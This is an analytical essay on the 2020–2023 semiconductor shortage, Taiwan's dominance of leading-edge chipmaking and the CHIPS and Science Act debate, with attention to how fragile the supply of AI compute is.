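# The 2020–2023 chip shortage and the fragility of AI compute supply

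## How the chip shortage arose and why it stopped car production

During the 2020–2023 chip shortage, carmakers and many other manufacturers could not buy enough computer chips to keep their production lines running. The shortage began in the second half of 2020, was worst for carmakers in the third quarter of 2021, and had mostly eased by the middle of 2023. The car industry suffered most and lost production of more than twelve million vehicles. People who write about AI policy often cite the shortage as a warning, because the processors that train and run AI models come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan. Whether the warning applies to AI depends on how the shortage worked, which in turn depends on how chips are made.

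### How chipmaking works

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and manufacture chips. Others, such as Nvidia and AMD, only design them and pay a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which in 2021 held more than half the world market for made-to-order chips, according to TIME. A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. Other plants, many in Southeast Asia, then test and package the chips.

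A node is a generation of chipmaking process. Engineers name nodes in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer nodes. In 2021 leading-edge chips, those made on the newest node in commercial production, were at 5 nm. Most chips in cars are legacy chips, made on nodes at least ten years old. A customer cannot simply move a design from one foundry to another, even at nominally the same node, because engineers tailor each design to one company's process.

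Chipmaking is also slow and expensive, as the policy analysts Kleinhans and Hess explain in *Understanding the global chip shortages* (2021). Processing a wafer takes 12 weeks on average and up to 20, and with testing and packaging, a chip can take more than six months. A fab for 5 nm chips costs about $20 billion. Its owner recovers that money only by running the machines around the clock at 80% of capacity or more, so fabs have little room for a sudden rise in orders. Customers could pay a fab to keep spare capacity for emergencies, but they have had no incentive to. Enlarging an existing fab takes a year or more, and building a new one takes about three years. When the shortage began in the third quarter of 2020, fabs were already running at 95% of capacity on average.

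### From cancelled orders to full fabs

In the first half of 2020, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected the pandemic to depress sales for a long time. Chipmakers quickly filled the free capacity with orders from electronics companies, since people working and studying at home were buying laptops and games consoles, and data centres needed servers. Some Chinese firms were also stockpiling chips because they feared the United States would cut them off from American technology, as it had the telecoms company Huawei in 2019.

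Car demand then recovered sooner than carmakers had planned for. American car production was back at its 2019 level by July 2020 but began falling in November for lack of parts, according to the Chicago Fed's *Why the Automotive Chip Crisis Isn't Over (Yet)* (2022). Carmakers order parts to arrive just before they need them and keep few in stock, so they ran out quickly. No fab had spare capacity for them. They were also minor customers, accounting for less than 12% of the chip market, and most did not deal directly with foundries. TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told TIME that when car companies blamed TSMC, he answered, "You are my customer's customer's customer." A carmaker typically buys an electronic module from a parts supplier, which buys the chips from a chip company, which may order them from a foundry.

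The cancelled orders explain how the shortage began better than why it lasted. The Chicago Fed calls this explanation accurate but incomplete. It notes that the average number of chips in a car doubled between 2017 and 2021, while capacity for legacy chips grew by only 2% a year, against more than 10% for the chip industry as a whole. Legacy capacity grew slowly because of cost. Owners of old production lines paid off their machines long ago and have tuned them until almost every chip works, so they can sell a simple chip for less than a dollar. A new line would start with expensive equipment and more defects, and TechCentral reported that nobody was building one because it made no economic sense.

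In 2021, demand for chips exceeded what working factories could make, and some of the factories supplying the car industry also stopped. In February a winter storm cut the power in Austin, Texas, and Samsung, NXP and Infineon suspended production there for several weeks. On 19 March a fire burned for five and a half hours at a fab in Naka, Japan, that belongs to Renesas, a major supplier of chips to carmakers. It burned 11 machines, about 2% of those in the building, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire* (2021). It also damaged the pure-water and air-conditioning equipment, which stopped production in the whole building. About two-thirds of the building's products could in principle be made elsewhere, but demand was so high that Renesas could not move them all at once. Production restarted on 17 April and returned to its earlier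 level on 24 June. In *UPDATE 10* (2021), Renesas expected shipments to recover around the third week of July, four months after the fire. Later that year, lockdowns in Malaysia closed plants that test and package chips, which held up finished wafers.

Buyers lengthened the backlog by ordering more chips than they needed. Suppose a buyer that needs 100 chips of a standard type fears late delivery, so it orders 100 from each of two suppliers and plans to cancel the slower order. The suppliers now see demand for 200 chips. If each can fill only half of every order, this buyer gets all 100 chips it needs, while a competitor that needs 100 and orders 100 from one supplier gets only 50. Every buyer therefore has a reason to over-order, and the apparent shortage grows with each one that does. Ordering from two suppliers is not possible for a chip that only one fab can make. Researchers call the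 general pattern, in which orders vary more than customers' real demand, the bullwhip effect. Economists have discussed it for over a century, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025).

It is hard to establish how much of the shortage came from double ordering. In March 2021 Liu said that "double booking" was part of the cause and that world capacity for 28 nm chips, many of which go into vehicles, exceeded demand. United Microelectronics, a smaller Taiwanese foundry, said it had no spare capacity for almost any type of chip, including 28 nm (Taipei Times, 2021). Both statements can be true, because duplicate orders fill a fab just as real ones do. Liu also told TIME that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, which suggests that somebody was hoarding. He had an interest in this explanation because carmakers were blaming his company. Still,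 it is plausible that some firms held large stocks while others had almost none.

### The Commerce Department's survey

The best evidence on buyers' stocks comes from the US Department of Commerce, which in September 2021 asked companies that make and use chips about supply and demand. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, published in January 2022, drew on more than 150 responses, including ones from nearly all the major producers. Median demand for the chips that buyers singled out was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and supply had not kept pace. Respondents named fab capacity as the main bottleneck and did not expect relief within six months. The department also cited the industry's trade association, which reported that fabs had been running above 90% of capacity since the second quarter of 2020. It used the results to urge Congress to subsidise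 American chip factories.

The figure that drew most attention was the fall in buyers' median stock of chips, from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. It covers only the products that respondents found hardest to get, so a company might have had five days' worth of one part and months' worth of all the others. The article *Chip armageddon reveals how terrifyingly fragile the U.S. supply chain actually is* (Leonhardt, 2022) reported it as the typical inventory of all chips, which is a much stronger claim.

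The scarce products were mainly legacy chips. They included microcontrollers (small single-chip computers that control one function of a machine) at nodes such as 40, 90, 180 and 250 nm. They also included analog chips, which manage power among other things, at nodes as old as 800 nm.

The loss of stock mattered so much because stock keeps a plant running when a supplier closes. Suppose a car plant runs every day and its supplier of one chip closes for 21 days, with deliveries resuming as soon as it reopens. A plant that starts with 40 days of stock keeps working throughout and has 19 days of stock left, while one that starts with 5 days of stock stands idle for 16 days.

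The delay is longer if the closure also ruins the wafers in process. The supplier then has to start new ones, which take 12 weeks, so the next chips arrive 105 days after the accident. Even the plant with 40 days of stock would stand idle for more than two months. Stocks of the pre-pandemic size could cover a short closure but not the loss of a full production cycle.

### Why one missing chip holds up a whole car

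The consultancy Roland Berger, quoted by the Chicago Fed, estimates that a petrol car contains more than 1,000 chips, about 95% of them legacy chips. Each car needs a fixed number of each chip. If a carmaker has 700 of one microcontroller and enough of every other chip for 1,000 cars, it can finish only 700 cars, and the chips for the other 300 sit in a warehouse. Even a cheap chip can hold up production. The Japan Times (2021) traced part of the crisis to the display driver, a one-dollar chip that passes basic instructions to a screen. Without it, a manufacturer cannot finish a screen for a laptop or a car.

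Carmakers had good reason to pay more for chips. The chips in an average car were worth about $500 in 2020, while each car that went unbuilt cost its maker tens of thousands of dollars in revenue. But paying more could not shorten the months that a wafer spends in the fab, and switching to a similar chip was also slow. Chips for cars have to survive vibration and temperatures from −40°C to 150°C. Before using a new source, a carmaker must qualify it separately for each product and each factory, a process that can take months.

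Carmakers saved some production by building vehicles without certain parts, at least for a while. In March 2021 Ford built F-150 pickup trucks without some electronic modules and held them until the modules came, as *Ford to Delay F-150 Production Amid Microchip Shortage* reported. The missing modules mostly ran the windscreen wipers and the entertainment system, according to The Drive's *Partially Finished Ford F-150s Are Being Held After the Assembly Line*, and a carmaker cannot sell a truck without wipers. General Motors built pickups without a fuel-management module, which reduced fuel economy by one mile per gallon. Other carmakers left out USB ports or limited hands-free driving.

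Plants therefore closed. In the same month, Ford cancelled three shifts at its factory in Louisville, Kentucky, and suspended Fiesta production in Cologne for more than two weeks, Just Auto reported. In April, Ford expected to lose about half its planned second-quarter output.

### Losses, profits and the end of the shortage

The research firm S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023) estimates that a lack of chips reduced world vehicle production by more than 9.5 million in 2021 and another 3 million in 2022. The firm compared carmakers' announced stoppages with its own estimates of their planned production. Other baselines give larger numbers. The insurer Allianz's *Missing chips cost EUR100bn to the European auto sector* puts the shortfall at 18 million vehicles, measured against 2019 output, and the Chicago Fed puts it at more than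 35 million for 2020 to 2022. The Chicago Fed's figure includes every cause of lost production, including the plant closures of spring 2020, so it is a poor measure of the chip shortage's effect.

The usual figure for the auto industry's lost revenue in 2021 is $210 billion. It comes from *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021), a September forecast by the consultancy AlixPartners that assumed 7.7 million lost vehicles, or about $27,000 each. The firm had forecast $60.6 billion in January and $110 billion in May. Leonhardt and others later repeated the September forecast as though it were a measured result. S&P Global Mobility later counted more lost vehicles than AlixPartners had assumed, so the forecast probably did not overstate that number.

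Losing revenue did not necessarily reduce carmakers' profits. General Motors sold 6.3 million vehicles in 2021, 18% fewer than in 2019, according to AutoInformed. Its 2021 net income was still $10 billion, the highest in the company's history, according to *GM Reports 2021 Full-Year and Fourth-Quarter Results, Including Record Earnings*. With fewer cars to sell, carmakers raised prices, cut discounts and put their scarce chips into the most profitable models. New vehicles in the United States cost 11.8% more in December 2021 than a year earlier. Much of the harm therefore fell on car buyers and on workers who lost shifts.

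Toyota also had a record year, with net income of 2.85 trillion yen in the twelve months to March 2022. It is a weaker example of profiting from scarcity, though, because it sold more vehicles than in the year before and exchange rates added 610 billion yen to its operating income. It had also stockpiled critical chips, which Kleinhans and Hess think helped it keep producing for much longer than most of its competitors.

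The shortage ended gradually. American car production returned to its 2019 level in August 2022, and Toyota built a record 9.13 million vehicles in the year to March 2023, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. S&P Global Mobility could attribute only about 524,000 vehicles lost in the first half of 2023 to the chip shortage. Demand for phones and PCs had cooled, and some chipmakers had switched capacity to car chips. Deliveries had also become predictable enough for carmakers to plan around them. New fabs could not have contributed much, because one started in early 2021 would have opened around 2024.

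S&P Global Mobility warned at the time that there was still too little capacity to make legacy chips. In October 2025 carmakers again had little time to find simple chips for power windows and wipers. This time, China had barred the chipmaker Nexperia from exporting them after the Dutch government took control of the company. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that he saw the problem as "a political issue", according to Ford Authority's *Ford CEO Jim Farley Says Chip Shortage May Impact Automaker* (2025).

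## Dependence on TSMC and Taiwan in Chip War and CSET's research

The car industry's troubles came mostly from buyers wanting more chips than working factories could make, whereas the fear about AI chips is mostly about an interruption, in which factories or trade routes stop supplying them. China's ban on Nexperia's exports was a small interruption compared with the very large one that losing Taiwan's fabs would cause. The best-known account of that danger is *Chip War* (2022), a history of the industry by Chris Miller, an economic historian at Tufts University.

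### Miller's account of the pandemic shortage

Miller treats the pandemic shortage and the loss of Taiwan as different problems. In *The CHIPS Act could relieve some semiconductor chokepoints*, Adams (2022) quotes him as saying that the shortage "wasn't a problem of supply", because chip output rose in both 2020 and 2021. In *Chip War*, Miller writes that output rose 13% in 2021, to more than 1.1 trillion devices, but he gives the increase as 20% in *The Chips That Make Taiwan the Center of the World*, his magazine adaptation of the book's Taiwan chapter. He blames carmakers for cancelling orders and keeping too little stock, and he takes the growth as a sign that international supply chains worked.

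Total output is a poor test of this, because a car needs particular chips. Suppose the world makes 1,000 chips a week, and 20 of them are a microcontroller that only one fab can make. A fire halves that fab's output while all other fabs raise theirs by 10%. World output rises to 1,088, but carmakers can finish only half as many cars. In 2021 the Texas storm, the Renesas fire and the Malaysian lockdowns all reduced the supply of particular chips while the world total kept rising. Miller mentions the lockdowns in the book but gives them little weight.

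He is still right about the main cause. Fabs were nearly full before any of these accidents, and Renesas was back to its earlier output in about three months, so the accidents cannot explain a shortage that lasted more than two years. Employ America, a policy research group, raises a better objection. It points out that companies invest in capacity according to the demand they expect, so supply in 2021 depended on demand in earlier years. On this view, the slow growth of legacy capacity before the pandemic was a supply problem even though no factory had stopped.

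If Miller is mostly right, the shortage is good evidence of how much production a manufacturer loses when a chip is missing, but weak evidence of how likely Taiwan's fabs are to stop. Miller uses it to illustrate lost production in an interview with Sacks in *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, where he cites the thousands of nearly finished cars that waited for one last chip.

### How TSMC came to make most advanced processors

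Morris Chang, a former executive at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments, moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run a government research institute, according to AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry* (2023). Two years later he founded TSMC to manufacture chips without designing them, when almost all chips came from companies that did both. Taiwan's government supplied 48% of the starting capital and pressed wealthy Taiwanese to invest. In *Chip War*, Miller describes a businessman who declined after three meetings with Chang but invested soon after the prime minister telephoned him.

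Customers trusted TSMC with their designs because it sold no chips of its own, whereas Samsung made phones that competed with those of many of its foundry customers. Serving many customers also gave TSMC more volume than its rivals. Miller explains in Hear This Idea's *Chris Miller on the History of Semiconductors, TSMC, and the CHIPS Act* that this volume lowered costs and gave TSMC's engineers more production to learn from, so their processes improved faster.

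Rising costs drove other companies out of leading-edge chipmaking. In 1965, 17 American companies made integrated circuits, and a leading-edge production line cost about $1 million, according to the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) in a review of *Chip War*. By 2001, about three dozen companies worldwide worked at the leading edge, and a fab cost $2 billion. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain, and a production line costs around $15 billion. GlobalFoundries, the largest American foundry, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018. It had spent $1.5 billion on development and was installing the machines when its executives decided that a foundry of its size could never make the process profitable.

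Flamm complains that Miller neglects these economics, especially the learning curve, by which the cost of each chip falls as a company's total past output grows. He also writes that the industry's increasing concentration "goes unnoticed" in the book. That is too harsh, since Miller says that GlobalFoundries' withdrawal reduced the number of leading-edge companies from four to three. But Flamm is right that Miller credits Chang's vision and government support and says little about why so few companies can survive at the leading edge. The reason matters to anyone who wants a second TSMC, because a new competitor would need TSMC's volume of orders as well as its machines.

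By the time *Chip War* appeared, TSMC made about 90% of the world's most advanced processors. Taiwan made almost all the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI in data centres. Taiwan's share is smaller for the older processor chips used in cars and household goods. Miller told Sacks that Taiwan has 31% of the world's capacity for these chips and that China has another 23%.

### The argument about losing Taiwan

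In the final chapter of *Chip War*, "The Taiwan Dilemma", Miller argues that dependence on Taiwan is dangerous because the island makes most leading-edge chips, other countries could not replace its output for years, and a war, a blockade or an earthquake could stop production.

Nobody seriously disputes that Taiwan dominates leading-edge production, but the usual figure of 90% covers a small part of the industry. Wong and Plummer (2023), in *Silicon Triangle*, report that less than 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 was for nodes below 10 nm, and that a complete electronic system also needs memory and often analog and power chips. Asia Times similarly complains that a reader of *Chip War* could conclude that only cutting-edge processors and memory matter. This objection narrows the 90% claim but doesn't make Taiwan less important, because the island also makes more than 20% of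 the world's legacy chips (Schell, Diamond and Ellis, in *Silicon Triangle*). More recently, American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* put TSMC's share of chips below 7 nm at 80–90%, mostly made in Taiwan, with output in Arizona growing.

Miller estimates that rebuilding Taiwan's lost capacity elsewhere would take at least half a decade. New fabs would need trained staff, many of whom live in Taiwan, and machines that few companies make. The scarcest are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs more than $100 million, and its laser alone has 457,329 parts. Chipmaking machines also contain chips, and in 2021 ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials both reported delays because they could not get enough of them. If Taiwan's fabs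 stopped, the companies making replacement tools would be short of chips too.

This last problem is probably the easiest to solve, because governments could give toolmakers priority for chips in an emergency. In 2021 toolmakers had to compete with every other buyer. A stronger objection is that Miller's estimate of half a decade is for replacing all the lost capacity, and production of the most valuable chips might recover much sooner. Samsung and Intel already have advanced fabs outside Taiwan, but customers would have to rework their designs for them, and there is little spare capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that companies planning to add computing power still name chip manufacturing as the bottleneck.

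An earthquake is the weakest of Miller's three threats. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck Taiwan in 1999 and stopped chip production for only a couple of days. Miller says a stronger one will come eventually, but he also calls a massive earthquake a low-probability risk.

In an interview with Kuo (2022), Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said that any large conflict in the Taiwan Strait would at least disable Taiwan's chip industry and might destroy it. He called the idea that China could seize the fabs intact "fanciful". The fabs depend on materials and software updates from the United States, Japan and other countries, and a few angry engineers could sabotage them. Miller also doubts that China would destroy the fabs out of spite, since its own companies need the chips.

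Miller worries more about limited pressure. China might send its navy to inspect some ships sailing in and out of Taipei. A blockade is an act of war, but the United States might not want to shoot first, and doing nothing could break Taiwan's will to resist. China could then demand that TSMC make chips for Huawei again or send engineers and know-how to the mainland. The fabs would keep running, but China would have a say in who got the chips.

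### Whether dependence on Taiwan deters China

Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the chip industry a "silicon shield". On this view, China will not attack an island whose chips its economy needs, and the United States will defend the island because it needs them too. Miller counters that countries often go to war with their trading partners. Germany relied on Russian gas and expected the trade to keep Russia peaceful, but Russia invaded Ukraine anyway, sacrificing the future of its gas industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* similarly concludes that American reliance on Taiwan's chips gives the United States a major stake in peace but does not make a war less likely.

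The comparison with Russia is imperfect. Russia gave up income from selling gas, while China would lose something it buys and cannot make, which should hurt more. Miller himself relies on the deterrent effect of dependence when he says that China would not destroy the fabs out of spite. His position is consistent if dependence protects the fabs from deliberate destruction but not from a war that starts for other reasons. It seems plausible that China's dependence on Taiwan's chips makes an attack somewhat less attractive, but how much less is very hard to know because it depends on how China's leaders weigh economic loss against control of Taiwan.

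Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, warns that TSMC can build only so many fabs abroad before Taiwan loses the shield's protection. Miller thinks this misreads history. He told Chau (2023), in *The World Would be Plunged into a Manufacturing Crisis Unseen Since 1929*, that the American commitment to Taiwan is older than the chip industry. He also considers full relocation implausible, because TSMC still makes most of its investments in Taiwan.

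*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how the United States might respond if China unified with Taiwan. Officials from the executive and legislative branches of the US government joined people from industries that use chips in a tabletop exercise, a structured discussion of how to respond to an imagined crisis. They considered both a peaceful unification and a contested one.

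The United States did badly in both scenarios and never gained an advantage. The players found no good short-term response because nobody had built alternative fabs beforehand. Martin and colleagues concluded that supporting Taiwanese resistance could bring economic turbulence too long and severe for American politics to sustain. They also argue that deterrence depends on which side could better withstand the loss of Taiwan's chips. If China could, dependence on those chips would make it bolder, even though the silicon shield is supposed to deter it.

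One exercise cannot show how likely these outcomes are. Most of the players did not know how interdependent the supply chain was or how long a replacement would take, so some of the bad results may reflect their lack of preparation. Their unfamiliarity is arguably a finding too, since several of them worked in government. The peaceful scenario suggests that the United States could be in serious trouble even without an attack on a fab.

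### What an interruption would cost

Miller estimates that losing Taiwan's fabs would cost trillions of dollars, possibly more than the COVID pandemic did. His reasoning, which he calls "back-of-the-envelope", assumes that all of Taiwan's fabs go offline, removing 37% of the world's production of logic chips (the chips that process data) and 11% of its memory chips. He infers that the world would produce 37% less computing power in the following year. This probably understates the loss, because Taiwan makes most of the fastest processors, and each of those supplies far more computing power than an ordinary logic chip. Only new computing power would be lost, since chips already installed would keep working.

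The chip industry's sales totaled about $556 billion in 2021, so a loss in the trillions has to come mainly from products that manufacturers could not finish. In the car industry, a lack of $500 worth of chips held up about $27,000 in revenue, or 54 times as much. At that ratio, losing $40 billion worth of chips would hold up more than $2 trillion in goods.

The ratio would be much lower for phones and AI servers, where chips make up more of the price. Lost revenue also overstates the economic damage, because a factory that stops producing also stops buying materials. But Miller's figure covers only the effects of missing chips, and a war would do much other harm. "Trillions" is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude but shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

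### CSET on concentration as an advantage and a weakness

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was studying AI chips before the chip shortage stopped car plants. In its early work, CSET examined how the United States could use the concentration of chipmaking against China. In December 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* identified lithography machines as the main chokepoint in China's supply of AI chips. A chokepoint is a production step that so few companies control that losing access to it halts every later step.

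Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained in CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020) that a developer can in principle train an AI model on older or general-purpose chips, but the costs become prohibitive. The companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, estimates that chips made with state-of-the-art technology (which it defines as 16 nm or below) are at least 10 times as cost-effective as older ones over a typical three-year life. Designing a chip specifically for AI improves the cost-effectiveness of training by a further 10 to 1,000 times. Multiplying the two gives an advantage of 100 to 10,000 times.

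Only 8.5% of the world's fab capacity could make such chips, and American, Taiwanese and South Korean companies controlled nearly all of it. Khan and Mann saw this as an opportunity for export controls, and the brief calls it a competitive advantage "that must be seized upon". Neither text treats Taiwan mainly as a risk. In January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* still listed Taiwan among the allies whose combined strength gave the United States its lead.

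By July 2021, with car plants closing, the emphasis had changed. Will Hunt (2021) told a House intelligence subcommittee in his testimony, *Microelectronics*, that Taiwan made almost all logic chips below 10 nm and that a disruption there could have devastating economic consequences. Hunt and Zwetsloot made the same case in CSET's comment to the Commerce Department. Their table gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic production and the United States none, and they call this "the greatest risk" among the concentrated parts of the supply chain.

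Hunt still held the earlier view. In the same testimony, he urged Congress to pay for American fabs and to stop China from buying advanced chipmaking tools. These recommendations are consistent because both respond to a lack of alternative suppliers. If only Taiwan can make a chip, China cannot get it when Taiwan agrees not to sell it there, and the United States cannot get it when Taiwan's fabs stop. Concentration helps the United States when its allies control a production step and can keep it running. ASML's factory in the Netherlands meets both conditions, whereas TSMC's fabs are within range of Chinese missiles. The United States could keep most of its leverage if some fabs moved to other allied countries, because those fabs would still need American, Dutch and Japanese tools.

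The two policies are somewhat in tension, though, because the more the United States cuts China off from TSMC's best chips, the less China loses if TSMC stops production, which weakens any silicon shield.

Flamm finds a different inconsistency in Miller's treatment of export controls. Miller thinks other writers exaggerate how much Western controls slowed the Soviet Union, yet he describes controls on China as potentially devastating, and Flamm wonders what changed. *Chip War* does answer this by arguing that chokepoints are easier to control when only a handful of companies supply the essential tools and software, which is much truer now than during the Cold War.

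China's armed forces depend on the same factories. CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022) examined 24 public contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. The buyers were ordering AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea, according to CSET's summary. Defense One (2022) reported that the researchers found no public record of orders for Chinese-designed high-end AI chips. Public contracts are only a small sample of military purchasing, and CSET's summary calls the evidence "a limited view". Still, it suggests that in 2020 a war over Taiwan would have threatened the Chinese military's supply of AI chips as well as America's.

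China has still not escaped this dependence. Sam Bresnick of CSET wrote in June 2026, in Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, that leading Chinese companies were still training models on American-designed chips, some of them in data centres abroad. In July 2025, Miller put SMIC, China's largest foundry, five to six years behind TSMC, according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). He also described a network of shell companies that had obtained several million chips from TSMC, apparently for Huawei, before the network was reportedly shut down in 2024. The scale surprised him because people had expected smugglers to get thousands of chips at most.

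## The shortage in the debate over the CHIPS and Science Act

The main American response to the shortage, and to dependence on Taiwan, was the CHIPS and Science Act, which pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. President Biden signed it on 9 August 2022. Its supporters presented it as a remedy for the shortage, although Congress had started work on it before the shortage began.

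### From the 2020 bill to the 2022 law

Members of the House introduced the first version of the act, the *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America Act* (2020), on 11 June 2020, while carmakers were still cancelling chip orders. Its supporters cited national security and competition with Asia, especially China. The United States' share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 10% by 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

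Congress put much of this bill into the annual defence bill, as the science-policy organisation SSTI reported. The defence bill became law in January 2021, after Congress overrode a veto that President Trump had issued for unrelated reasons. The law created a subsidy programme but did not fund it, according to CSIS's *The CHIPS for America Act*.

Congress took another 19 months to approve the money. The Senate passed a funding bill in June 2021, and the House passed a different one in 2022. When talks to reconcile them stalled, the Senate proposed a narrower bill on chip subsidies and then added some science funding, according to ACE's *President Signs CHIPS and Science Act, Investing Billions in Research*. Biden signed the final bill in the same month that American car production returned to its 2019 level.

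The shortage strengthened the existing case for the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) says the interruption of chip supplies "bolstered" older worries about relying on East Asia. Supporters, who before 2021 had to argue from possible events such as a war over Taiwan, could now point to idle car plants in Kentucky. They could also promise more benefits, and the title of the White House's *CHIPS and Science Act Will Lower Costs, Create Jobs, Strengthen Supply Chains* (2022) lists three before countering China.

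It is hard to know whether the law would have passed without the shortage. Congress created the programme before most of the car plant closures, so competition with China was probably enough reason to create it. The shortage may have mattered more for the funding, but Congress did not agree on any during the worst months for carmakers.

### The Commerce Department's case for $52 billion

In January 2022 the Commerce Department published its survey. The accompanying press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, called on Congress to pass the Senate's bill and fund the $52 billion Biden had proposed. The department argued that buyers now held so little stock that a few weeks' closure of a foreign fab could shut an American factory. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, called rebuilding domestic manufacturing "the only solution to solve this crisis in the long-term".

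The survey showed that fabs were full and stocks were low. That is a reason to want more fabs and more stock, but it is weak support for the conclusion that the fabs had to be American. Fabs in the United States could be disrupted too, and the Texas storm of February 2021 had stopped some of them.

Holding more stock would also have been much cheaper. A plant that builds 1,000 cars a day, each with $500 worth of chips, would spend $20 million on a 40-day stock. A single idle day would cost it about $27 million in revenue, at AlixPartners' figure of about $27,000 a car. Carmakers could not have built up such stocks in 2021 without making the shortage worse for everyone else, but they could do it in calmer years. However, stock would not make up for losing Taiwan's fabs for years, and the department's remedy makes much more sense for that danger.

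### What the law provides

The chip section of the law, the *CHIPS Act of 2022*, provides $52.7 billion. Of this, $39 billion is for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research, spread over fiscal years 2022 to 2026. The other $2.7 billion goes to smaller funds for defence, international cooperation and training. Companies that take the incentives may not significantly expand chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for legacy chips (28 nm or older for logic).

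A separate tax credit originally returned 25% of what a company invested in making chips or chipmaking equipment, or up to $5 billion on a $20 billion fab. It covers old nodes as well as new ones.

Congress reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion in manufacturing money, about 5%, for chips on mature nodes and required the Commerce Department to fund both advanced and mature production. The reserve was not in the defence bill, and it is the part of the law that most clearly reflects the car industry's shortage.

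### Legacy or leading-edge chips

The chips that ran short in 2021 were mostly legacy chips, and the Commerce Department's own press release said so. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, nevertheless advised spending most of the money on the leading edge. Leaving aside the $2 billion reserve, he divided the other $37 billion like this:

- at least $23 billion for leading-edge logic chips
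- $5–10 billion for one large fab making DRAM, the main working memory in computers
- whatever remained, about $4–9 billion, for two to five legacy logic fabs

The $23 billion comes from an estimate of what it would take to meet all American demand for leading-edge logic until about 2027. Hunt assumed that the United States accounts for a quarter of world demand, or 69,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 76,000 at 2 nm. A typical fab processes 35,000 wafers a month, so each node needs about two fabs. At roughly $5 billion in subsidy for each 3 nm fab and $6 billion for each 2 nm fab, the subsidies total about $10 billion for 3 nm and $13 billion for 2 nm. Hunt wanted TSMC to get two of the four fabs and Intel and Samsung one each, roughly in proportion to American demand for each company's chips.

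Hunt gave three main reasons for putting legacy chips last. First, their production is less concentrated, since Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States all have significant capacity, and allies could add more. Second, companies could redesign legacy chips for newer fabs in an emergency, though this is expensive and takes at least months. Third, delaying leading-edge investment would raise its cost. He expected the subsidy needed to attract one leading-edge fab to roughly triple within ten years, by which time catching up might be unaffordable. He warned against concentrating on the legacy chips "that have made headlines over the last year".

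CSET gave the Commerce Department the same order of priorities: leading-edge logic, then DRAM, then legacy logic. It also asked for more advanced packaging capacity in the United States.

Hunt's plan is well suited to a war over Taiwan but poorly suited to a repeat of the 2021 shortage, because a new 3 nm fab does little for a carmaker waiting for a microcontroller. He ranked chips partly by revenue, which he concedes is "only a rough proxy for importance" and which undervalues parts like the one-dollar display driver. He also accepts that a shortage of one cheap component can hold up a whole product, which is partly why he left some money for legacy logic. *Betting the House*, from the newsletter Semi-Literate, was more critical, arguing that spending $39 billion on leading-edge logic and memory would do little for the resilience of American supply.

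The government could not have afforded to solve both problems. Hunt cites an industry estimate that even $50 billion in subsidies would raise the American share of world capacity only from 12% to 13 or 14%. His choice therefore seems right to the extent that losing Taiwan would be far worse than another car shortage. But it means politicians were using the 2021 shortage to sell a law that mostly addressed a different problem.

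### Objections to the subsidies

An obvious objection was that the fabs would open too late to ease the shortage. The Commerce Department announced its first final award in September 2024, more than a year after the shortage had mostly ended, and recipients expect to finish their last projects in 2033. Supporters could reply that they were preparing for the next disruption. ITIF's *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology CHIPS Incentives Program* (2022) cites a prediction that without government help the American share of world capacity would fall below 10%. Preparing for later disruptions is a reasonable defence of the law, but it doesn't support the claim that the law would fix the shortage.

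Free-market critics such as Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute objected that chipmakers were already investing. TSMC had announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, and Samsung announced one in Texas in November 2021. Because companies could anticipate the subsidies, these plans are weaker evidence that subsidies were unnecessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill. TSMC later delayed its second Arizona fab, citing uncertainty about its subsidy as one reason.

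The critics have a better case about more recent investment. TSMC's award was worth up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans, about 4% of the $265 billion it has now promised to spend in the United States. When TSMC brought its second fab forward from 2028 to 2027, an executive credited demand for AI. The award probably helped TSMC get started in Arizona, but it cannot explain much of the later expansion. The tax credit might, because it covers a far larger share of the cost.

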